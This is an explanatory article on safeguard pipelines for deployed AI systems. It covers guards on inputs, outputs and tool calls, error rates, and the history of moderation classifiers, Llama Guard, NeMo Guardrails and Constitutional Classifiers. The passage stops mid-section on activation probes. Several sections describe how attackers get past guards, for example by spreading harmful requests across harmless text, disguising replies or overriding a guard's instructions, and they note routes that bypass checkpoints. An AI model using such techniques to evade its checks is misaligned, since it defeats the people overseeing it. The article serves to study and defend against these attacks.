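# Safeguard pipelines in production AI systems: how requests are allowed, blocked, logged and reviewed

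## What a safeguard pipeline does and how its errors are counted

A safeguard pipeline is the set of checks, decisions, records and human reviews around a deployed AI system. It determines whether a user's request reaches the system, whether an action the system proposes goes ahead, and whether a reply reaches the user. The task agent is the AI system that does the user's work. Most task agents are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, and many can also use tools such as a customer database or a payment service. A guard is a component that checks a request, a response or an action. It may be a fixed rule (such as a list of banned words), a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or a second language model that follows written instructions on what to look for.

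Companies run guards because some users ask for help with something dangerous or illegal, and some of those users try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Outsiders may also hide instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read, which is called prompt injection. Many problems involve no attacker, such as when a customer pastes a card number into a chat window or an agent cancels the wrong order. In 2022 a typical pipeline was a moderation filter that looked for a few categories of offensive text. By late 2026 pipelines also covered what agents do with their tools.

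### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent to cancel order 123 and types out the card number for the refund.

The input guard checks the message before it reaches the task agent. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a commercial input guard that scans each prompt for card numbers, hateful or dangerous content, malicious links and signs of a jailbreak. If it finds a card number, it either removes the digits and passes on the rest or blocks the whole message, depending on its settings. When it blocks the message, the customer sees a reply such as "Avoid sharing sensitive financial details." Model Armor checks each message without the earlier conversation, so it can miss a request that a user spreads over several harmless-looking turns.

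If the guard removes the digits, the task agent reads the rest and calls a tool to look up the order. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio*, the manual of a product for building agents, describes checks at four points: before a message reaches the model, when the model requests a tool, when the tool returns data, and before the response goes out. The returned data is checked because an outsider may have written some of it, such as a delivery note in an order record. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, therefore counts tool results and the agent's stored memory as inputs that need checking, along with the user's words.

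Next the agent proposes the cancellation. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* uses almost the same example. The run pauses at the cancellation tool, the application saves the state, a person approves or rejects the action, and the same run continues from where it stopped. An automatic guard can also catch obvious mistakes at this step. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, the guard returns a faulty tool call to the agent with a note on what is wrong, such as a missing customer number. The agent may try again a limited number of times. If those attempts fail, the guard blocks the call, alerts a person and gives them the full history.

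The agent now drafts its reply, and the output guard checks it for confidential information, unsafe content or offers of services the agent cannot provide. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for customer-facing agents, treats this check as the last point of enforcement, which can stop a bad reply even after an attack has influenced the agent. The pipeline also logs each guard's decision and the policy version it applied, which is the exact, dated set of rules and thresholds in force at the time. People review a few of the cases. At Microsoft, for example, authorized employees may examine flagged prompts and responses and confirm or correct the automatic classification.

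In OpenAI's toolkit, input guards run only for the first agent in a chain and output guards only for the agent that produces the final answer, which leaves gaps that are easy to overlook. If the support agent hands the customer to a refunds agent, the refunds agent's input guard does not run. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that carries out the action.

### The decisions a guard can make

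Products use different names for the outcomes, but nearly all of them fit a short list.

- Allow: the request, response or action goes ahead unchanged.
- Allow and log: it goes ahead, and the pipeline records that the guard objected. Google Cloud calls this "inspect only" and recommends it as the starting point for a new policy. It is the usual way of running a guard in shadow mode, on real traffic but without enforcement.
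- Redact: the guard removes the offending part and passes on the rest. UiPath, which sells automation software, lets customers strip chosen fields from what a tool receives or returns, and warns that the agent may do worse work if the missing field was important.
- Fall back: a less capable model answers the flagged request. The user still gets a reply, with less potential for harm.
- Hold for approval: nothing happens until a person decides.
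- Block: the request, response or action stops.

Developers choose separately what the user sees after a block. In Google Cloud's tool for building customer-service agents, *Guardrails* offers a fixed sentence, a reply that the model writes from instructions, or a transfer to another agent. Blocking a tool call may cause an agent to fail at the whole task if it needs that tool.

### Why a trained model still gets a separate guard

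Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a safeguard pipeline adds a second layer of protection. The best evidence that this layer is worth having comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model with safety training alone, and 4.4% of the time when classifiers also checked inputs and outputs. These were deliberate attacks, so the 86% doesn't measure how the model handles ordinary rude or risky questions, but it does show that training to refuse can fail when someone works to defeat it.

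A guard is also easier to change than the model. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a guard for tool use, points out that an external check requires no retraining and catches mistakes the trained model still makes. A shop may want its agent to avoid discussing competitors, or to stop issuing refunds above a certain sum from Monday. The model's developer did not train it to follow these rules, but the shop can add them to a guard in an afternoon.

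The extra layer has its own weaknesses. Kim and colleagues report that attackers who adapt to a model-based guard often get past it, and that rules take a lot of human work and generalize poorly. Layers can also interfere with each other. For example, a guard that cleans up text may delete the safety instructions that a later guard depends on.

### Blocking checks and parallel checks

Running a guard takes time, so a designer has to choose between a blocking check and a parallel one. In a blocking check, the task agent starts only after the guard has finished. In a parallel check, both start at once, and the pipeline halts the agent if the guard triggers. This reduces the delay, but the agent may act before it is halted. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which documents parallel running as the default for input guards, warns that the model may already have used paid computing or run tools by then. This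 hardly matters for a question about opening hours, but an order could be cancelled before the guard blocks the request.

Some input checks cannot run in parallel with the model. TrueFoundry's gateway, which sits between applications and models, runs yes-or-no checks alongside the model, but a check that changes the text has to finish first. Otherwise, the model could read a card number, for example, before the check redacted it.

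An output guard can't run until there is output to check, and these delays add up when an agent makes many tool calls. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) therefore places a single check just before the final reply, where the guard can assess the reply together with all the tool calls behind it. This is quick, although any payment or deletion has already gone through by then. The design suits agents that mostly look things up, but an agent that can spend money also needs a check before the tool runs.

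Streaming shows the user the reply as the model writes it, which creates a similar problem. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that its service releases finished segments and stops when the filter detects a violation, so the user may read part of an answer before the filter cuts it off.

### When the guard itself fails

Guards crash and time out like any other software. When this happens, a pipeline that fails closed blocks the request, and one that fails open lets it through unchecked.

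Large vendors differ on what happens when a filter fails. If the filter on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, and the only sign is an error message inside the response, which the developer's software has to look for. Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* lets customers set Model Armor to fail open or closed, and the default is closed. Splunk's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?*, a vendor's explainer, suggests that safety-critical guards should fail closed, while checks on tone or formatting may fail open. For cybersecurity agents that need human approval, OpenAI advises failing closed if the reviewer does not answer in time.

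### Threshold, miss rate, false-block rate and precision

Many guards produce a score and act when it exceeds a threshold. Google's threshold is based on how confident the filter is that content breaks a rule, whereas Microsoft's is based on how severe the content is and is set separately for prompts and responses. The labels can mislead, since Google's "High" is the most permissive setting, at which the filter acts only when it is nearly certain.

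A guard can make two kinds of error. It can allow a harmful request, which is a miss, or stop a legitimate one, which is a false block. In June 2026 a developer posting on a Microsoft forum as dw-eastwind (2026) described a typical false block, in which the Azure filter rejected a routine product search for a gas detection tube, a piece of workplace safety equipment. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors partly to inaccurate detectors and, more importantly, to unclear boundaries between safe and unsafe.

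Three ratios describe the errors:

- miss rate = misses ÷ all harmful requests
- false-block rate = false blocks ÷ all legitimate requests
- precision = harmful requests blocked ÷ all requests blocked

The first two describe the guard on a given kind of traffic. Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. If *p* is the harmful share of all requests, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, then

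precision = *p*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *m*) + *f*(1 − *p*)]

When *p* is small, the second term in the brackets outweighs the first, and most blocks are mistakes even if the guard is good. Psychologists call the failure to notice this the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which 8 of 100 requests are malicious and a detector is right 90% of the time on both malicious and harmless requests. It flags about 7 of the 8 malicious requests and about 9 of the 92 harmless ones, so only 44% of its flags are correct. *StepShield* (2026) applied the formula to two guards that watch for agents going astray, using a test set where 8.1% of cases were bad. A language model that caught 95.4% of the bad cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones had a precision of 60%. A pattern-matching guard caught 86% of the bad cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so its precision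 was 8.9%.

### One million requests a day

Harmful requests can be far rarer than 8%, especially if the guard checks only for serious harm. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The guard catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest.

The guard blocks 95 harmful requests and misses 5. It also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate requests, or ten to eleven for every harmful request it blocks. Of the roughly 1,095 blocks, 95 are correct, a precision of about 9%.

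The guard is still useful, because a request it blocks is several hundred times more likely to be harmful than a random one. That is ample reason to withhold a reply or check the request again, but a poor reason to close someone's account. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a useless measure here because a guard that never blocked anything would be right 99.99% of the time, compared with 99.9% for this one.

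Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row below is the example, and the figures in the other two rows are invented but plausible.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Misses | False-block rate | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80 | 20 | 0.01% | about 100 | 44% |
| As in the example | 95 | 5 | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
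| Lower | 99 | 1 | 1% | about 10,000 | 1% |

Moving from the middle row to the lower threshold stops four more harmful requests but adds about 9,000 false blocks, or some 2,250 for each extra harmful request stopped. No company would accept that many to stop an insult, but one might to stop help with a biological weapon, so a single threshold for every kind of harm makes little sense. Google Cloud likewise advises tuning each category separately and keeping its strictest setting for high-stakes ones.

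The example's 0.1% lies between two figures from Anthropic. Its first classifiers raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean about 3,800 false blocks a day on the example's traffic. Their successor refused 0.05% of requests, or about 500 a day on the same traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that rate from a month in shadow mode, using a cascade of two guards. The first uses little compute and checks everything, then sends only suspicious cases, about 5.5% of the traffic, to a second that uses more.

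Published benchmarks tend to show much higher error rates. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and singled out PolyGuard-8B for its low error rates on prompts, yet that model still missed 9.58% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the safe ones. At a million safe requests a day, that would mean about 91,000 false blocks daily. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline cases than a safety benchmark, so the real figure could be far lower, but a company would have to measure it on its own users to know.

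If the guard is down for an hour at the same traffic level, about 41,700 requests arrive, and perhaps four of them are harmful. Failing open lets those four through, while failing closed blocks every request and so turns away about forty times as many legitimate users in that hour as the working guard does in a day.

Misses are much harder to count than false blocks. Reviewers can read all 1,095 blocked requests and see which were legitimate. The five misses are among nearly 999,000 allowed requests, and a reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one. Companies therefore estimate the miss rate from test sets and from red-teaming, in which people attack the system with permission. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those attacks resemble real ones.

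## 2022 to 2024: moderation filters and the first guard models

The first companies to offer language models to the public had to use filters built for social media, usually Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, insults and threats. Three systems published between August 2022 and December 2023 were built for language models. OpenAI trained a classifier partly on its own traffic, NVIDIA released a toolkit in which developers write the checks, and Meta trained a language model to check text against a list of forbidden content. All three still had direct successors in 2026.

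### OpenAI's moderation model

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described the classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service that scores a text for each category of harm. The five main categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Three severe subcategories also had their own scores: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence. The definitions also covered what to let through, such as sex education or hate speech quoted for commentary.

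People labeled the training examples, and the team found that vague instructions led to inconsistent labels, which made training less effective. Staff met regularly to discuss disputed cases and added their decisions to the instructions. They also audited the labels. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare, so for each category auditors checked ten examples that labelers had marked as harmful and ten that the model rated as probably harmful.

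Finding harmful examples was harder than labeling them. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so 10,000 random prompts would yield about four of the first and two of the second. OpenAI's answer was active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next:

1. The team draws a large random sample of production traffic, masks personal details and scores every text with the current model.
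2. It picks some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model is least certain.
3. People label these texts, the team retrains the model on them, and the next round starts with the improved model.

To test the loop, Markov and colleagues started from 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000. They then repeated the procedure with random choices. About 40% of the texts the loop chose were harmful, compared with 3.4% of the random ones, and the loop found 22 times as many hateful threats. The resulting model also improved more in every category. However, if the current model confidently scores a new kind of harm as safe, only the random picks can uncover it.

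The paper measures accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is 1 minus the miss rate, and the area summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds. A perfect guard scores 1, and a guard that guesses at random scores about the fraction of the test set that is harmful.

By this measure, real traffic was far more useful for training than public data. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.06 for self-harm on production text. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised this to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labeled production examples raised it to 0.62. For hate, the same steps raised the score from 0.42 to 0.55 and then 0.84. The team also used artificial examples to reduce bias, because an early version of the model had classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. They wrote sentences that applied the same insult to groups of people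 and to objects such as blankets, so that the model would stop treating the mention of a group as hateful in itself. This reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The table shows scores on OpenAI's public test set, including those of the model that replaced the original in 2024.

| Category | Perspective API | OpenAI, 2022 | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
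| Hate | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Violence | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Self-harm | no such category | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Sexual content involving minors | no such category | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Hateful threats | no such category | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Graphic violence | no such category | 0.61 | 0.82 |

OpenAI's moderation filter outperformed Perspective in 2022 partly because the test used OpenAI's own definitions. On a test set from Perspective's makers, Perspective did better in four of five categories.

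The 2024 model is built on GPT-4o, a much larger language model. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it also checks images in six categories and improved on its predecessor in 98% of 40 languages tested. It has 13 categories, including advice on how to commit crimes, which the 2022 list lacked. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the same active-learning cycle of production data, expert labels and artificial examples that the earlier model used. The table suggests that the new model is much better on harassment and violence but no better on hate.

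Developers can now get a response along with scores for both the request and the response. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals rather than block automatically, because even a refusal may trigger a flag if it discusses something harmful. It also warns that developers may need to adjust their thresholds whenever it upgrades the model.

### Llama Guard

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier like OpenAI's infers its rules from thousands of labeled examples, without access to the policy itself, so changing a rule means retraining. *Llama Guard* (2023), by Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta, instead put the rules into the guard model's input.

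Llama Guard is a language model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run with little compute. Its input has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's message or the agent's reply, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the numbers of the violated categories. Developers can still set a threshold, using the probability the model assigns to the first word of its answer as a score.

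Unlike earlier moderation tools, Llama Guard distinguishes between a user asking for something and an AI system providing it. In the Llama Guard paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard rates the question safe and the reply unsafe, under the category for criminal planning.

The researchers trained the model to follow whatever list of categories it received. Meta's in-house red team labeled about 14,000 prompts and responses under six categories, and the researchers trained the model on three quarters of them. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". If the model has learned to apply only the listed categories, deleting criminal planning from the list should change the verdict on the tiger reply to "safe" without retraining. A developer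 can add or rewrite a category in the same way.

Inan and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard could adapt to different category definitions by running it on OpenAI's 2022 data, which doesn't follow Meta's. Llama Guard scored 0.837 on the precision-recall measure with Meta's categories in its prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories and two to four examples of each. OpenAI's own classifier scored 0.856. Editing the prompt helped, but Llama Guard scored almost as high without the edits, probably because the two companies forbid much the same things. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the guard would work with an unusual list, such as one that forbids talk of competitors' products.

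On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts, against 0.764 for OpenAI's classifier and 0.728 for Perspective. This comparison favored Llama Guard because the other two had no categories for guns or drugs. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations that none of the three had trained on, the scores were much lower and closer together, at 0.626, 0.588 and 0.532.

These averages do not show the high rate of false blocks. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard caught 86.4% of the harmful prompts in Meta's test set with a precision of 88%. About 48% of the prompts in the set were harmful, which implies that the guard also flagged about 11% of the harmless ones. On the example service with a million requests a day, that rate would cause about 110,000 false blocks a day instead of 1,000, although real traffic is easier to classify than these test prompts.

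*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), an early critique, objected that a guard working from a written list of categories offers no guaranteed reliability, because each verdict depends on how well the model understands those categories. The objection also applies to classifiers trained on examples, but a written list at least lets a developer see what the guard is supposed to enforce.

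Meta kept the design and extended it. Microsoft's page *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes a version that works in eight languages and covers some tool calls, for search and running code. Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and reads both images and text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Llama Guard 4's 14 default categories, which developers can still edit. One category forbids specialized medical, legal or financial advice, so the developers of a pharmacy chatbot would need to remove or rewrite it.

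OpenAI adopted the idea in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard that reads a full written policy and reasons about it before giving a verdict. Developers can read the reasoning to see why it flagged something, but reasoning did not make the guard reliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that when several policies were applied to each text at once, the larger version got every verdict right for only 46.3% of texts. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing, up to 16% of the total in some launches. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small classifiers like those in the Moderation API first and passes what they select to an internal reasoning guard.

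### NeMo Guardrails

Llama Guard only classifies conversations. It does not determine which checks run, in what order, or what the user sees afterwards. Two months earlier, *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) had introduced an NVIDIA toolkit that left those choices to developers. The toolkit sits between the user and the task agent, and developers write its rules in Colang, a language that mixes English and Python.

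A rule takes the form of a flow, a short script for part of a conversation. One flow might specify that if a user asks about politics, the agent replies that it cannot answer. Another might run a jailbreak check after every message and replace the reply with a fixed notice if the check fails. For each message, the toolkit works in three steps:

1. A language model summarizes the message as a short label, such as "ask about capabilities", guided by similar examples that the developer has supplied.
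2. If the label matches a flow, the toolkit takes the next step from that flow. If none matches, the language model makes up a next step.
3. The language model writes the reply that this step calls for.

The flows are fixed, but a model still has to predict which one applies, so a rule against discussing politics depends on the model recognizing political questions however they are worded. Rebedea and colleagues tested this kind of recognition with 231 messages from bank customers, covering 77 kinds of request. The best model chose the right label 82% of the time when near matches counted. When only exact matches counted, it was right 77% of the time with all of the developer's examples and 50% with one example per kind of request.

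For moderation, the toolkit asked a language model yes-or-no questions, first about the user's message and then about the reply. The test used 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts, with two OpenAI models of the time as task agents.

| Task agent | Checks | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | none | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | input only | 87% | 3% |
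| text-davinci-003 | input and output | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | none | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | input and output | about 99% | 2% |

The checks made a large difference for the weaker model. The stronger model already refused nearly all harmful prompts, so the checks stopped only about six more, and they also blocked two helpful prompts. The measured false-block rate was 2%, but with so few prompts the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%.

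The toolkit could also check facts. One check sampled several answers to the same question and looked for disagreement, a sign that the model was making things up. On 20 questions with false premises, this check raised the number that gpt-3.5-turbo handled properly from 13 to 19.

This was slow because each of the three steps needed its own language model call and had to wait for the previous one. A reply took about three times as long as usual and cost three times as much. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.21 describe a new engine that runs input and output checks in parallel, and NVIDIA now puts the delay from five such checks at about half a second. For many checks, the 2023 version put a question to a general-purpose model, but developers can now use trained guard models instead, including NVIDIA's own, which sorts text into 23 categories.

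Version 0.24 has explicit decisions to allow, block or transform a text, and it distinguishes a block under the policy from a check that failed to run. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that version also describe a fix to the new engine. Previously, if the engine could not read a content-safety guard's answer, it counted the check as passed, so the pipeline unintentionally failed open.

### What the early systems lacked

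None of the published scores came from tests in which attackers adapted to the guard. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that their model coped poorly with deliberate misspellings, and Inan and colleagues warned that prompt injection might alter or bypass Llama Guard's verdicts. Prompt injection is a risk of the design, because a guard that follows written instructions may also follow instructions in the text it is judging. This risk remains. In a 2025 test of gpt-oss-safeguard in ordinary chat, the smaller version resisted 51% of attempts to override its instructions, compared with 64% for the general model it was made from. OpenAI recommends the guard only for classification, so the chat result suggests a weakness but does not measure how often the guard's verdicts can be overturned.

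The early guards also checked too little of each exchange. NeMo's output check covered the reply without the question, but a reply such as "Yes, that amount is fine" can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asked. Llama Guard's check of a reply did include the question, but Meta had built its training data from single prompts and responses, so the data had no examples of harm that emerges over several turns. Later exchange classifiers were designed mainly to judge the request and response together.

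Finally, these guards classified the content of text and had little or no information about an agent's actions. An agent can cancel the wrong order without writing anything hateful, violent or sexual. OpenAI's current moderation service does read the arguments and results of tool calls, but it scores them for the same 13 kinds of harmful content, none of which covers a payment to the wrong account.

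A guard can check only what passes through the point where it is installed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. Five of them, including programs that keep running after the tool call has ended, bypass every checkpoint outside the core of the operating system.

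## 2025 to January 2026: classifiers trained from written rules

The guards of 2022 to 2024 learned from texts that people had labeled, many of them insults, threats and other material that is easy to find online. Requests for detailed help with a chemical weapon are far rarer, so a company cannot collect thousands of them from its logs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's solution, in which staff write rules for what is allowed and forbidden, and language models generate training examples from those rules. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the resulting guards, a kind of test that the published scores of the earlier systems did not include.

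The guards are meant specifically to stop universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training needs a detailed and correct answer at nearly every one. An attacker who gets such an answer 60% of the time would get through ten steps in a row about 0.6% of the time. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, which real steps are not, and Sharma and colleagues offer their own version only as an illustration. It still explains why they count how many questions a single technique can get answered, and worry less about one leaked answer.

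### From a constitution to training examples

The written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list what the guard should allow and what it should block. The constitution for chemical weapons permits questions about household chemicals and high-school chemistry, and forbids help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals. The permitted topics matter because a guard trained only on forbidden examples may block chemistry in general.

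Anthropic turns the constitution into a guard in four steps:

1. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests for the topics on both lists, then writes answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slip in.
2. Software makes variants of these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
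4. Researchers add harmless texts from outside contractors and train language models on the whole collection to tell harmful from harmless.

When a new danger appears, staff edit the constitution and repeat the steps. A guard that takes its rules from a prompt, like Llama Guard, needs no retraining. Sharma and colleagues preferred training because it let them correct specific weaknesses and replace a large prompted model with a small trained one.

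The system has an input classifier, which reads the user's request, and an output classifier, which reads only the reply. The output classifier scores the reply after every token (a word or part of a word). Each score estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. When a score passes the threshold, the pipeline stops the reply, though the user may have already seen the beginning.

The training method accounts for the fact that the pipeline cannot undo a decision to stop. At first, it uses each token's own score. Over the first three quarters of training, it gradually shifts to using the highest score so far, so an early false alarm in a harmless reply is also penalized at every later token.

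### A robust prototype and a usable version

Anthropic built its prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected. Through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, it invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that worked on all ten of its test questions. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Language models graded each answer by comparing it with an unprotected model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. A software error made one appear to pass by letting through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

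The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The result therefore shows that guards of this kind can withstand determined attackers, but it provides little evidence about whether a usable one can.

For the usable version, the team trained both classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and extended the list of permitted topics. They also chose new thresholds to stop as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false blocks under fixed limits. For example, on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the guarded system's refusal rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than an unguarded system's.

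The figures given earlier for Anthropic's first classifiers, including the 0.38-point rise in refusals, come from this version, which also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer requests and cost less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to do the same job. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could be anywhere between roughly 0.2 and 0.6 points. It was also measured with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. With the broader CBRN constitution, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

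Most of the added protection came from the input classifier. On a sample of prompts from the bounty program, 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the prototype's input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public jailbreak challenge. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the target as a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the new classifiers. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four of them got through all eight. The four needed about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. Answers that passed scored an average of 4.8 points for detail, compared with 7.0 for an unprotected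 model, though the gap is partly because people moved on as soon as an answer passed. Anthropic later counted one universal jailbreak against this generation of classifiers.

### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI also used two models in sequence, but divided the work differently. *ChatGPT agent*, the safety documentation for an agent OpenAI released in July 2025, describes a monitor for biological threats that checks user messages, tool calls and final answers. A fast classifier determines only whether the text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model compares the text with a list of threat categories and judges whether it is safe to show. OpenAI may also ban users whose conversations the system flags.

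OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of texts about biology. In testing, it caught 96.0% with a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous cases with a precision of 64.7%, on a test set that OpenAI had filled with borderline cases and with jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Everyday traffic should be easier to classify. The pipeline stops a dangerous text only if both models flag it, so the pair would catch about 80% of cases this hard (0.96 × 0.838) if their errors are unrelated.

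A topic filter is easy to define, and an attacker has to hide both the subject and the intent to get past it. However, it also sends biology students' homework to the more compute-intensive model. Anthropic's later cascade saves more compute because its lightweight guard looks for signs of harm instead of a topic. OpenAI still kept its approach, and OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports that the company activated the same class of safeguards for that model.

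### Why separate checks failed

Further testing of Anthropic's classifiers revealed two kinds of weakness, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* attributes to the decision to judge requests and replies separately. A harmful exchange could pass if neither half looked harmful on its own. Some attackers spread a forbidden request through harmless material so that the input classifier did not detect it. Others got the model to phrase its reply so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the request.

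Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including unprotected models to practice on, internal documents and live classifier scores. They found universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

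These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker, because it had to deal with the disguise while answering. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The large gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier. It first reads the request, as an input classifier does. While the task agent writes its reply, the classifier reads the new text in small batches, together with everything that came before. Llama Guard had already classified replies together with their questions, but Anthropic's classifier does so continuously and can stop a reply before it is finished.

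Anthropic's existing input classifier could do this as it was, without a new training method. It was larger than the old output classifier, so having it read every reply increased the computation used for safeguards by half.

Anthropic compared the designs by paying people to attack them and try to get answers to eight CBRN questions. A technique counted as a serious vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five of the eight. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one technique worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

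### What a cascade saves

A cascade reduces the cost by running the expensive guard on only some of the traffic. Its cost per exchange is

cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the price of the cheap guard, *c*₂ the price of the expensive one, and *f* the fraction of traffic that the cheap guard escalates. In Anthropic's first cascade, both guards were exchange classifiers. The cheap one cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the expensive guard costs 1, the cascade costs

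0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

which saves 57% compared with running the expensive guard on everything. The cheap guard accounts for 0.33 ÷ 0.43, or 77%, of the total.

In total, Anthropic cut compute use by a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier. This exceeds the cascade's saving because Anthropic also moved to newer models and made its software more efficient. Updating the more compute-intensive guard alone cut compute use threefold. Multiplying that by the cascade's saving gives about 7 instead of 5.4, probably because the one third and the 10% are rounded.

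The first guard, which uses less compute than the second, can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a check by the second guard. A miss is more serious because the second guard never sees the exchange. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, warned that attackers may therefore concentrate on the first guard, which is weaker. Their own cascades sometimes did slightly better than the second guard alone, because the first guard cleared harmless texts that the second would have blocked. They doubted that this advantage would hold against an attacker who had learned to get past the first guard.

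Even if the first-stage guard escalated nothing, the cascade's relative compute would still be 0.33, so to save more, Anthropic needed a way to screen all the traffic with much less compute.

### A probe on the model's own activations

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the model normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a single score, *z*. A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful, and the formula 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns the score into a probability. Training the probe only means finding good values for the weights and the constant.

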